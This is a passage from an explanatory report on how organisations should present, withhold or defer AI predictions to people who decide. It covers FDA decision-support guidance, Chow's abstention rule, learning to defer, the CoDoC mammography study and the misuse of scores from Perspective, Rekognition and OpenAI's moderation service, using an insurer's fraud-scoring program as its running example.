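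The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk scores. Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* reports that the 2022 guidance ruled them out and the new guidance dropped this language. The FDA now lists the program that predicts heart attacks as an example of enforcement discretion, though Cooley cautions that the FDA doesn't say scoring is always permissible.

Under the FDA's text, software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion, but the agency is choosing not to act on that. It could presumably change this policy without a change in the law. Cooley goes further than the FDA's text when it describes single-recommendation software as potentially "non-device".

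When a program recommends only one antibiotic, it implies that all the others are unsuitable, and the doctor can't verify that from the reasons in favour of the one it chose. A line such as "penicillin excluded because of allergy" would help her, particularly if the allergy had been recorded by mistake. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate.

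### Supporters and critics

Supporters think the rule is workable. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises that software will probably not be regulated as a device if it uses the kind of facts doctors already use, offers suggestions rather than orders, and explains its reasoning well enough for a doctor to judge it. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

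Much of the earlier criticism was that the FDA regulated too much. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, writes that the 2022 version "set a dismal record for pushback". Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy accused the agency in 2024 of departing from the Cures Act, and describes the reaction to the new version as milder. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, object that the FDA made more than minor changes without asking for public comment, which they call unusual.

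Others are more concerned about what the guidance leaves out. It mentions AI only in a list of possible methods, and Covington notes that it doesn't explain how newer products, such as chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (AI that produces text or images) and asked for comments. In October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare provider groups were lobbying the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

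The providers were talking about regulated devices, but their argument also raises a problem for the exemption. If a hospital can't evaluate a tool, a doctor is unlikely to be able to do so between two appointments. She may still be able to check a particular recommendation. For example, she can notice that it ignores an allergy without knowing how the developers tested the model. This suggests that an organisation should have specialists evaluate the program as a whole, and should give the person who decides a short summary of their findings along with the facts of the case.

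The FDA bases its list on its experience evaluating software and cites no study in which doctors who had this information caught more errors. The law doesn't require such a study, because its test is what the software is intended to let doctors do. Explanations had mixed results in experiments, so the list is better evidence of what a doctor would need to check an output than of how often she would check it.

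### A list for the claims office

The FDA's four groups translate fairly easily into questions that a handler might ask about the fraud program:

| Question | About the program (given once) | About the claim (given each time) |
|---|---|---|
| Is it meant for this? | "For private customers' theft and damage claims. Untested on business policies." | "Warning: business policy." |
| What did it use? | "Uses the form, the policy and earlier claims, but no weather data." | "Earlier claims not found." |
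| How far can I trust it? | "Of claims scored 90%, about 60% are fraudulent." | "Few past claims resemble this one." |
| What might be wrong here? | "May treat a renewed policy as new." | "Policy three weeks old, but customer since 2016." |

The insurer would show only the lines on the right that apply. For the laptop claim, those might be the missing police report number and the policy's age. A routine claim might have none.

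The insurer can give handlers the description once, but it needs to date the description and tell them about any later change that makes it inaccurate. When the engineers correct the inflated 90% scores, for example, the third line becomes wrong, and a handler who remembers it will trust the new scores too little.

Handlers also forget limitations, and one who read in January that the program has no weather data may not think of it on the morning after a hailstorm in June. Printing the limitation on every claim would teach her to ignore it. A better design repeats it only when it matters, for example by adding "There have been forty similar claims from this street since yesterday. The score doesn't take weather into account." A simple count of recent claims is enough to trigger this message, even without weather data.

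The screen should show unexpected values on a separate line. Suppose a customer claims $800.00 for a laptop, but the decimal point is lost and the program reads $80,000. The score jumps to 70%, and the explanation correctly gives the amount as the main reason. A handler might see that as blatant fraud. If the screen also shows that the claim is 100 times the usual amount for a laptop, she is more likely to suspect a typing error and check the form.

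To test whether the list works, the insurer could plant errors like this one in 50 settled claims and count how many its handlers find with six minutes per claim. It could then give a second group the same claims with ten minutes per claim. If the second group finds far more of the errors, the handlers have the information they need but too little time to use it.

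## When should the system withhold its output or pass the case on?

The insurer could let the fraud program settle easy claims so that its handlers have more time for difficult ones. It could also hide the program's score on claims where the score is likely to mislead. Either way, someone has to decide which cases the system shouldn't answer. *Abstention* means the system gives no output on a case because it is too uncertain. *Deferral* means it passes the case to a person who should be able to handle it better.

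### Chow's rule

The standard rule for abstention, which Chow published in 1970, compares two costs. The system should answer only if the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of referring the case to someone else. Suppose that any wrong answer costs the insurer $1,000, and that it costs $50 to refer a claim to a handler, who always gets it right. If the program's confidence in its answer is s, answering is cheaper when

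(1 − s) × $1,000 < $50, so s > 95%.

More generally, if a referral costs a fraction c of what an error costs, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − c. For a yes-or-no question, this gives two limits. If c is 5%, the program pays a claim that scores below 5%, refuses one that scores above 95%, and refers everything in between.

On the day in the earlier calibration table, 800 claims scored 1% and the other 200 scored between 10% and 90%. The rule would have the program pay the 800 and refer the 200:

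| Policy | Referrals | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program answers every claim | 0 | 46 | $46,000 |
| Handlers decide every claim | 1,000 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Chow's rule | 200 | 8 | $18,000 |

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that if referrals cost too much, it is cheaper to answer every time. Suppose a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question costs an insurer $1,000. The likelier answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so the expected cost of an error is at most $500. If a referral costs more than that, the insurer should never make one.

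The costs can also differ between claims, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which c depends on the case. Suppose referring a claim for a burnt-out factory takes half a day of a specialist's time and costs $200. If an error still costs $1,000, the program would need only 80% confidence to settle the claim itself. That is far too low for such a large claim, so the insurer has to raise the cost of an error as well.

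*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule gives the best results only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which side of the limit a case falls on. If the limit is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

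However, errors that move a score across the limit can be expensive. If the program were slightly more overconfident and scored the 20 claims now at 90% as 98%, it would refuse them all itself. Wrongly refusing the eight honest customers among them would cost the insurer $8,000, while referring all 20 claims would cost $1,000.

### Who decides the other 800 claims?

Under Chow's rule, the program pays 800 of the 1,000 claims, including eight fraudulent ones, without a handler looking at them. The insurer has therefore automated 80% of its claim decisions, even though a person decides every difficult case. A company that describes this arrangement as "AI supports our handlers" leaves out how most of its customers' claims are decided.

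Abstention can also work in a way that leaves every decision to a person. The program shows its score when it is confident and shows nothing when it isn't, and a handler decides either way:

| | Program settles confident cases | Program only withholds advice |
|---|---|---|
| 800 claims above 95% confidence | The program pays them | A handler sees the score and decides |
| 200 other claims | A handler decides | A handler decides without a score |
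| Handlers' time, at six minutes a claim | 20 hours | 100 hours |

The second design takes five times as much of handlers' time, which helps explain why much of the research is about the first. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes studies in which AI automatically cleared the lowest-risk mammograms, so radiologists had between 20% and 70% fewer to read. In some designs, the AI also recalled the highest-risk women for further tests, and nobody could cancel the recall.

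For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that AI handled an average of 42.3% of images without a radiologist across the studies it reviewed. The AI detected 97.8% of abnormal images on average. Radiologists' detection rates range from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease. The AI's average is higher, but the AI and radiologist figures come from different studies with different patients.

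Hospitals can also use AI to add human review instead of removing it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two people read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI's output was "recall", two or three senior readers looked again, with the suspicious areas marked, and made the final decision.

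The insurer could copy this by hiding the score until a handler has decided. If she approves a claim that scored 90%, a colleague reviews it. On the day in the table, that would mean at most 20 extra reviews, or two hours of work. These reviews would help catch fraud, but they wouldn't protect an honest customer whose claim the first handler wrongly refused, unless the insurer also sent refused claims with low scores for review.

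### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats every referral as equally useful, which is reasonable only if handlers are equally good at all kinds of claim. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting a type of skin cancer that lacks the usual dark pigment. A model that follows a fixed confidence limit will pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting this cancer, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

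Their alternative is *learning to defer*, in which engineers train the system on where the person is likely to be right as well as on where the system itself is uncertain. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the objective as a quantity to minimise:

L(h, r) = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 1) ].

Here x stands for the facts of the case, y for the right answer, h(x) for the program's answer and m for the person's. The program defers when r(x) = 1 and answers when r(x) = 0. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over all cases. L is therefore the share of all cases in which the program answers wrongly or defers to a person who does.

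The best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the program to be right. If a referral costs $50 and an error costs $1,000, the handler has to be more than five percentage points more likely to be right. With some invented accuracy figures, the two rules give different results:

| Kind of claim | Program is right | Handler is right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
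| Stolen laptop | 88% | 97% | Refer | Refer |
| Antique jewellery | 75% | 65% | Refer | Program answers |
| Water damage | 92% | 95% | Refer | Program answers |

For water damage, a referral avoids three errors in every hundred claims. That saves $30 per claim and costs $50.

Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the person does equally well on every case. They also say that, for fairness, the model should defer less often on a group of patients if doctors are more biased against that group than the model is. An insurer whose claims handlers are biased against a group of customers would still have to deal with that bias, because some of the group's claims will reach a handler anyway.

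The simplest way to build such a system is to train the program as usual, estimate separately how often the handler is right, and compare the handler's accuracy with the program's. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste the program's limited capacity. Suppose handlers are perfect at car claims, which make up most of the total, and the program is too simple to learn both car and household claims well. If engineers train it on everything, it may be mediocre at both, but if they train it together with the deferral rule, it can concentrate on household claims and pass on the car claims. Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer, so it requires little change to an existing model.

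*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a system that learns both who should receive each case and what information to send with it. The system also considers what the person and the information cost. The insurer's program might send a roof claim to a property specialist with a weather report, and pay for the report only when it is likely to change the answer.

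### What the training data must contain

To learn when to defer, a system needs past cases with both the right answer and the person's answer. The insurer has years of handlers' decisions but knows the right answer mainly for claims that someone investigated. Comparing the program's confidence with the handlers' can't replace data on how both perform on the same claims. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that, in general, nobody can work out from the two sets of predictions alone where each is better, even if both are well calibrated.

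This shortage of data affects the research too. Madras and colleagues simulated their human decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. Mozannar and Sontag also used simulated experts in several of their tests, including the one on chest X-rays. Simulated doctors make mistakes in a pattern the researchers chose, and real doctors may be less predictable.

Staff also change. A system that has learned that handlers are poor at assessing antique jewellery will still not pass those claims to them after the insurer hires a jeweller. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, because people tend to make similar mistakes. That would give the insurer a reasonable starting point, but it wouldn't account for the jeweller's skill. Researchers are still working on this problem, for example in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

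Deferral also changes the handlers' work. Before, 5% of the claims a handler read were fraudulent. If she reads only the 200 that the program refers, 42 of them, or 21%, are fraudulent. She may become more suspicious of everyone, or tire sooner without easy claims in between, so the accuracy that the insurer measured before deferral may no longer apply. And since nobody reads the other 800 claims, the insurer won't notice if fraudsters learn what a low-scoring claim looks like.

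A partial remedy is to send handlers a random 20 of those 800 claims each day, without telling them which claims are checks. After 50 days they will have read 1,000, of which about ten should be fraudulent. If they find 30, the program has stopped working as expected. The checks cost $1,000 a day in referrals, which is little compared with the $32,000 that Chow's rule saves over having handlers decide everything.

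### CoDoC

*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and partners that decides whether to rely on an AI's reading of a medical image or defer to a clinician, without changing the AI. CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more often right at each score the AI gives, based on past cases that record the AI's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It then accepts the AI's reading when the score is very low or very high, and passes cases with scores in between to a clinician.

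Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In the UK, two people normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The researchers compared the outcome of that process with the AI alone and with two settings of CoDoC:

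| Method | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to detect more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The first setting of CoDoC detected about 14 more cancers than the two readers but would have recalled about 250 more healthy women. The researchers counted this as no worse on false alarms because they had decided to accept a difference of up to five percentage points. The second setting was at least as good on both measures. DeepMind said it reduced false alarms by 25%, although the rounded figures in the table imply about 20%.

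The second setting also cut the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. That is a large reduction for a service short of radiologists, and it means no radiologist would look at the mammograms of roughly two thirds of the women.

Deferral didn't always help. The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the systems. For the two most accurate, the researchers let CoDoC learn from the same cases it would be tested on, to check whether any rule based on the AI's score could have done better. Even then, it barely improved on the AI alone. An insurer could run the same check on old claims before paying for a deferral system.

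Because CoDoC uses only the score, it treats two patients with the same score alike, even if the radiologist would be much better at one of them. For women over 70, the AI gave considerably more false alarms than the human reader. Even without information about age, CoDoC deferred more of these cases, but it still couldn't outperform the reader. The results for changes in staff were encouraging, as CoDoC improved at least one of the two measures for every reader whose decisions it hadn't learned from.

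All of this comes from historical data. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work "purely theoretical" and note that nobody used CoDoC with real patients. The study used decisions that readers made while working through ordinary screening lists, in which most mammograms are normal. It therefore can't show how well they would read a list made up only of the cases that the AI found difficult.

### Split the cases or share the prediction?

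In CoDoC's design, the clinician reads the deferred image without the AI. This hides a prediction that the hospital already has, which would be wasteful if seeing it helped the clinician decide. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information helps. They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions as well, with the patient's clinical history as well, or with all three. The researchers judged the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

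The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They moved their estimates closer to its predictions, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history, which the AI didn't use, reduced their errors by 4%.

The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a disease a very low probability, and worse when its prediction was in the middle range. The researchers traced this to radiologists giving the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and treating the two as independent when both came largely from the same X-ray.

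An invented example shows how the second mistake can do harm. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, and the AI also gives 30%, because of the same shadow. She has learned almost nothing new and should stay near 30%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, the two estimates combine to about 62%. Giving the AI less weight would reduce the error, but she would still raise her estimate without good reason.

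Agarwal and colleagues then used the experiment's data to calculate the best way to assign cases, given how these radiologists had behaved. Most cases were best assigned to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. The study did not test this arrangement in a hospital. The result also depends on radiologists making the two mistakes. If they could learn to combine the evidence correctly, it would be best to show them the prediction in many more cases.

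*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reached a partly different answer in a later experiment on a different task, in which people checked facts online with an AI's help. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added a negligible benefit, so nearly all the gain came from dividing up the cases. People also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, which makes their review of such cases less valuable than it looks.

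Both experiments suggest that the insurer's handlers may gain little from seeing a score of 40%. The results also support letting the program settle the cases it is confident about, but only on grounds of accuracy and cost. An insurer that wants a person to decide every claim, for accountability or because the law requires it, can still hide the uncertain scores.

### Algorithmic resignation

Chow's rule and learning to defer both work case by case. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) proposes that organisations also decide more broadly where to withdraw AI assistance, which it calls *algorithmic resignation*. The organisation builds these limits into the system instead of relying on employees to follow a policy. The organisation can block the output entirely, or add a warning or reminder that makes people less likely to use it.

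A system may withhold its output on cases it handles poorly, such as those unlike any in its training data. The decision to withhold may also depend on the user or the type of work. Junior doctors may benefit from a tool more than senior ones, although Bhatt and Sargeant note that seeing a prediction could also counteract an experienced doctor's overconfidence. A law firm might allow a chatbot for internal research but block it for advice to clients.

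In the claims office, the insurer could withhold scores for all claims on business policies, because nobody has tested the program on them, and for claims from any town that had a hailstorm that week. It could also hide scores from trainees for their first month, so that they learn to judge claims themselves.

Bhatt and Sargeant argue that resignation can save money, protect an organisation's reputation and help it comply with the law, but their short article doesn't test these claims. The earlier image-labelling experiment supports hiding poor predictions, while the income experiment by Ma, Lei and colleagues suggests that hiding too much can deprive people of correct advice.

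### Silence as a signal

An objection to all these designs is that people draw conclusions from a missing output. Suppose the program shows its score only when it is at least 95% confident. On the day in the table, 42 of the 200 claims without a score are fraudulent, compared with 8 of the 800 with one. Handlers will soon notice that claims without a score are more often fraudulent. The blank then serves as a rough score of 21%, so the insurer hasn't really withheld anything.

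A blank would do little harm if handlers interpreted it correctly, but it can have several causes. The program may have been uncertain, the claim may involve a business policy, or the database may have been briefly down. A handler who has learned to associate blanks with fraud could treat an honest shopkeeper as a suspect because of a database outage. If the program instead displays only warnings, she may make the opposite mistake and assume that a claim without one is safe.

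The insurer can avoid some of this by giving the reason, such as "No score: business policy" or "No score: earlier claims unavailable". This doesn't work when the reason is uncertainty, because the handler can still infer from "No score: program unsure" that the claim isn't one of the safe ones. The insurer could also hide the scores of 200 claims a day, chosen at random from those the program is confident about. The share of fraud among the blanks would then fall from 21% to 11%, but handlers would lose 200 useful scores a day.

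The same problem is worse with deferral, because every claim a handler receives is one the program couldn't settle. Mixing in the random sample of low-scoring claims would make this less obvious, but 20 easy claims among 200 difficult ones won't change her expectations much. It may be better to tell handlers that about a fifth of referred claims are fraudulent and the rest are honest.

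## What changes when the consumer is another program?

A handler can follow up a remark such as "no police report number", but a program uses only the fields its engineers wrote it to read. If the payment program reads only the score, the remark has no effect, and neither does a warning that the model has no weather data.

A yes-or-no flag is even easier to misuse. Suppose the fraud program gives no scores and simply marks some claims as "flagged". It catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly marks 5% of honest ones:

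| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 fraudulent claims | 45 | 5 |
| 950 honest claims | About 48 | About 902 |

That makes about 93 flags a day, of which about 48 are wrong, even though the program classifies almost 95% of all claims correctly.

A handler who sees "flagged" will probably take a closer look. But the engineer who connects the payment program may never have met the people who built the fraud program, and may take the word to mean "refuse". If so, about 48 honest customers a day get a refusal letter. At the figures used earlier ($4,000 lost for each wrongful refusal and $1,000 saved for each fraud caught), the wrongful refusals cost the insurer about $190,000 a day, while catching fraud saves it $45,000. If the payment program instead sent the same 93 claims to investigators at $50 each, the insurer would save the same $45,000 for less than $5,000.

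### What a usable output contains

To prevent such misreadings, the engineers on both sides can agree on an *output contract*, a specification of the fields a system provides, what they mean and what consumers may do with them. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, criticised the habit of passing predictions around as bare numbers. The authors, who worked at Google, wanted each prediction to carry information about the model behind it and how to use it. For the fraud program, a contract might have these fields:

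| Field | For the laptop claim | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | Consumers are stuck with someone else's cut-off |
| Label | "Worth investigating (above 5%)" | An engineer guesses what "flagged" means |
| Meaning | Chance that an investigation would find fraud | A consumer treats the score as the size of the fraud |
| Calibration population | Private customers' theft and damage claims | A consumer applies the score to business policies |
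| Model version | 4.2 | The scores change without notice |
| Status | "Scored" | A failed check looks like a low score |
| Missing inputs | Police report number | A partial check looks like a complete one |
| Permitted uses | Sorting claims and choosing which to investigate | A program uses the score to refuse claims |

The *calibration population* is the set of cases on which the engineers checked the score against reality. If half the claims in that set were fraudulent, and 90% of the claims that scored 90% were frauds, the odds of fraud at that score were 9 to 1. Among the insurer's real claims, honest ones outnumber fraudulent ones by 19 to 1, so the odds of fraud at the same score are 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. A program that refused every claim with that score would wrongly refuse about two thirds of them.

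Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores online comments from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", roughly how likely they are to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike most real comment sections. The paper also cites a study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A program that rejects everything above 0.8 would block only the English one.

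Perspective's output also didn't indicate when part of a comment had been left out. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters and that the published documentation didn't mention this. A comment that was polite for 501 characters and then threatened someone could therefore get a low score, and a program using that score couldn't detect that the threat hadn't been scored.

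The status field matters because many programs treat a missing number as zero. If the fraud program crashes, the payment program may read the empty score as 0% and pay the claim. Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for comment sections, is deliberately designed to do something similar. It sends each comment to Perspective and skips the check if no score arrives within 300 milliseconds, the default limit. This is reasonable for a website, where delays annoy users and a missed insult does limited harm. For insurance payments, it would be safer to hold the claim and alert someone.

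A contract has no effect on a program that doesn't check it. The insurer's engineers could write the payment program to stop when it receives an unfamiliar version number or status. They could also enforce the permitted uses by giving each consumer only the fields it needs. For example, if the payment program receives only a list of claims that are ready to pay, it can't treat a flag as a refusal.

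### When the model changes and the threshold doesn't

Suppose the payment program sends every claim that scores above 80% to investigators. On the day shown in the earlier calibration table, it sends the 20 claims that scored 90%, of which 12 are fraudulent. The fraud team then corrects its overconfident scores, so these claims score 60%. The scores are now more accurate, but the payment program sends nothing to investigators because no claim scores above 80%.

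Sculley and colleagues warned that correcting a system's errors without notice can harm another system that has adapted to them.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect for Perspective in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023, they rescored about 99,000 short texts that other researchers had scored before September 2020. The number scoring above a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. In a related set of longer passages, the number scoring 0.75 or more fell from about 25,000 to 5,228. The original researchers had chosen those passages based on their scores, so the drop on an ordinary website may have been smaller.

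The changes also affected comparisons between language models. A public ranking called HELM used Perspective to measure how often 37 models produced toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text less than six months after the ranking was made, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Jigsaw had a mailing list for announcements but said it couldn't notify users of every update.

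The simplest protection is to let each consumer stay on a named version until its engineers have tested the next one. Sculley and colleagues note that frozen versions go out of date and that maintaining several at once adds work. The insurer can also watch for changes itself. Pozzobon and colleagues advise people who run rankings to keep a control set of texts and rescore it regularly. The insurer could do the same with 500 settled claims, scoring them every night. If the number scoring above 80% changed noticeably, the payment program would stop acting automatically until someone had reset the threshold.

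### Consumers nobody knows about

The fraud team can warn other teams about a new version only if it knows who they are. Sculley and colleagues call systems that use a model's output without its makers' knowledge *undeclared consumers*, and describe them as "expensive at best and dangerous at worst". They typically arise when a model writes its predictions to a file or log that other people can read, and engineers under deadline pressure take whatever signal is most convenient.

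Say the fraud program stores its scores in the claims database. An engineer in the pricing department finds them and writes a program that raises the renewal price by 20% for anyone who has ever scored above 15%. The handler had dismissed the laptop owner's score and approved the claim after one phone call, but the owner now pays more each year because of that score. The handler doesn't know about this, and neither do the engineers who wrote "not for pricing" in a document that the pricing engineer never saw.

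Such a program can also change the data the model learns from. If honest customers leave because of the higher price while fraudsters stay, fraud becomes more common among customers with high scores. The next version of the fraud model may then score such customers even higher. Sculley and colleagues call this a hidden feedback loop, because the two systems affect each other only through the outside world.

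They recommend access restrictions and formal agreements with each consumer. The insurer could require every program to use its own key to read the scores, and could delete scores from the general database once a claim is settled. The keys would give the insurer a list of direct consumers only, because a program with a legitimate key can still copy the scores somewhere else.

### Amazon Rekognition and the 80% default

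Amazon Rekognition is an image-analysis service that can search a collection of photos for faces similar to a given one. It scores each face for similarity and returns only those above a threshold. According to Amazon's *SearchFaces* reference page, the threshold is optional and defaults to 80%. Amazon's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, written for a wider audience, recommends 99% where accuracy is important and says that 80% may be acceptable for a personal photo collection.

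In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, used the default setting of 80% to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and got 28 wrong matches. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* quotes Amazon's reply, which objected that 80% wasn't the right setting for public safety and recommended 99%. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a spokesperson who had earlier told police to use at least 95%, and BuzzFeed News reported that the company raised this to 99% a day later.

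Amazon repeated the test at its recommended threshold with about 30 times as many faces and reported no wrong matches. This supports its claim that the threshold matters a great deal. But a higher threshold also excludes more correct matches, and a count of wrong matches doesn't measure how many.

The size of the collection also affects how many people are wrongly matched. The ACLU's test involved about 13.4 million comparisons, and only one in roughly 480,000 produced an error. Yet about one in 19 members of Congress was wrongly matched, because the program compared each of them with 25,000 people. An engineer who tests a threshold on a few hundred pairs of photos could easily miss the problem.

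The ACLU's choice of setting seems a fair guide to what happens in practice. A program runs on the default unless an engineer changes it, and a recommendation on another web page doesn't change the code. Gizmodo asked the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, then Rekognition's only known police customer, whether it followed the 99% advice. A spokesperson answered, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." If the office's software left the setting blank, Amazon's default of 80% applied, even though no one there had chosen it.

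Amazon could prevent this by requiring every engineer to set a threshold. Instead, it has restricted who may use the service. According to AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, there is now a moratorium on police use of its face-comparison functions in criminal investigations. AWS also advises using Rekognition in public safety only to narrow down the possible matches for a person to review. It accepts that other uses, such as checking an employee's face along with a badge at a door, need no human review.

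### Perspective's advice and its customers

Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised early on against automated moderation, in which a program acts on the scores, because "the models make too many errors". Later documentation, which ModsysML reproduces, repeats the advice and suggests ways to choose a threshold. A site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and have a person review the rest. A publisher with a large team might review everything and spend the most time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is least certain.

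Some customers went further and acted on the scores automatically. Coral Project's add-on rejects comments above a threshold, by default 0.8. *Toxic Comments*, Coral Project's guide to the same product, describes a gentler process with the same threshold. Commenters get a warning and a chance to rewrite, and a moderator decides if the comment still scores above 0.8. The gaming platform FACEIT used the scores to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a person. Jigsaw publicised this in a press release, along with a 20% fall in toxic messages. It is hard to blame engineers for ignoring Jigsaw's advice against automation when Jigsaw also presents automated bans as a success.

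The service will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Programs that still depend on the service after that date will get no answer. If a site keeps using an add-on that skips the check whenever there is no score, the site could publish every comment unchecked, possibly without anyone noticing for a while.

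A site that switches to another service also needs a new threshold. One service's 0.8 may correspond to another's 0.3, so keeping the old threshold could change which comments the site blocks. The engineers have to score a few thousand old comments with the new service and see which ones the site would block at different thresholds.

### OpenAI's moderation scores

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers a moderation service that other programs can use. A program sends it text or images and gets back a general flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories, such as harassment and violence, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block something. It also suggests starting with the flag for a "first-pass decision", so a developer who reads quickly could conclude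 either that the output should only inform a decision or that it can serve as one.

The service handles missing answers better than many. When a developer requests moderation along with a generated text and the check fails, the program gets an error instead of scores. But seven of the categories cover only text, and the service returns 0 for them when it receives an image on its own. A photo of a handwritten threat would get a harassment score of 0, as would a harmless photo. Another field shows which types of input each score applies to, so a program can distinguish a category that wasn't checked from one that was checked and scored 0, but only if the developer writes it to read that field.

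The flag also doesn't show what score triggers it. In a forum post, *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a developer describes a customer who wrote in Portuguese that the time clock hadn't registered some employees. The service flagged the message for violence with a score of 35.6%, perhaps because the verb for clocking in also means "to hit". The developer had been blocking every flagged message, and changed his program to block only scores above 50%. That let this message through, but one harmless message is very little evidence for a threshold, and the new rule may also let through real threats that score 40%.

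It isn't clear what a score of 50% means, either. OpenAI's current guide calls the scores the model's "confidence". The forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes earlier documentation that warned developers not to interpret the scores as probabilities. Yet *OpenAI Moderation*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for a program that passes the scores on, describes them as calibrated probabilities. An engineer who reads only Mozilla.ai's page could reasonably set thresholds by weighing how bad each kind of error would be, but the scores may not support that.

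OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibration. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering the model under a single name ending in "latest", because the model can change while the name stays the same. The same problem made Perspective's results impossible to compare over time. The researchers suggest using models that anyone can download and keep, which at least stay the same until their users replace them.

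### Chains of language models

Language models can read a caveat in prose, but that may not be enough to keep warnings from being lost. Many systems now divide a job among several language-model components, each passing text to the next. For the insurer, one component might read the claim form, another find the policy, a third extract the amounts from the bills, a fourth compare them with the policy's terms, and a fifth recommend a payment.

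If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five succeed together with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Of 1,000 claims a day, about 226 would contain at least one error. To get 95% of claims right from start to finish, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time.

Real errors are often not independent. A badly scanned form may cause errors in all five components, and if all five always failed on the same claims, the system would process 95% of claims correctly. A later component may also catch an earlier mistake. The 77% is therefore an illustration, rather than a forecast, of how a whole system can perform poorly even when each component tests well.

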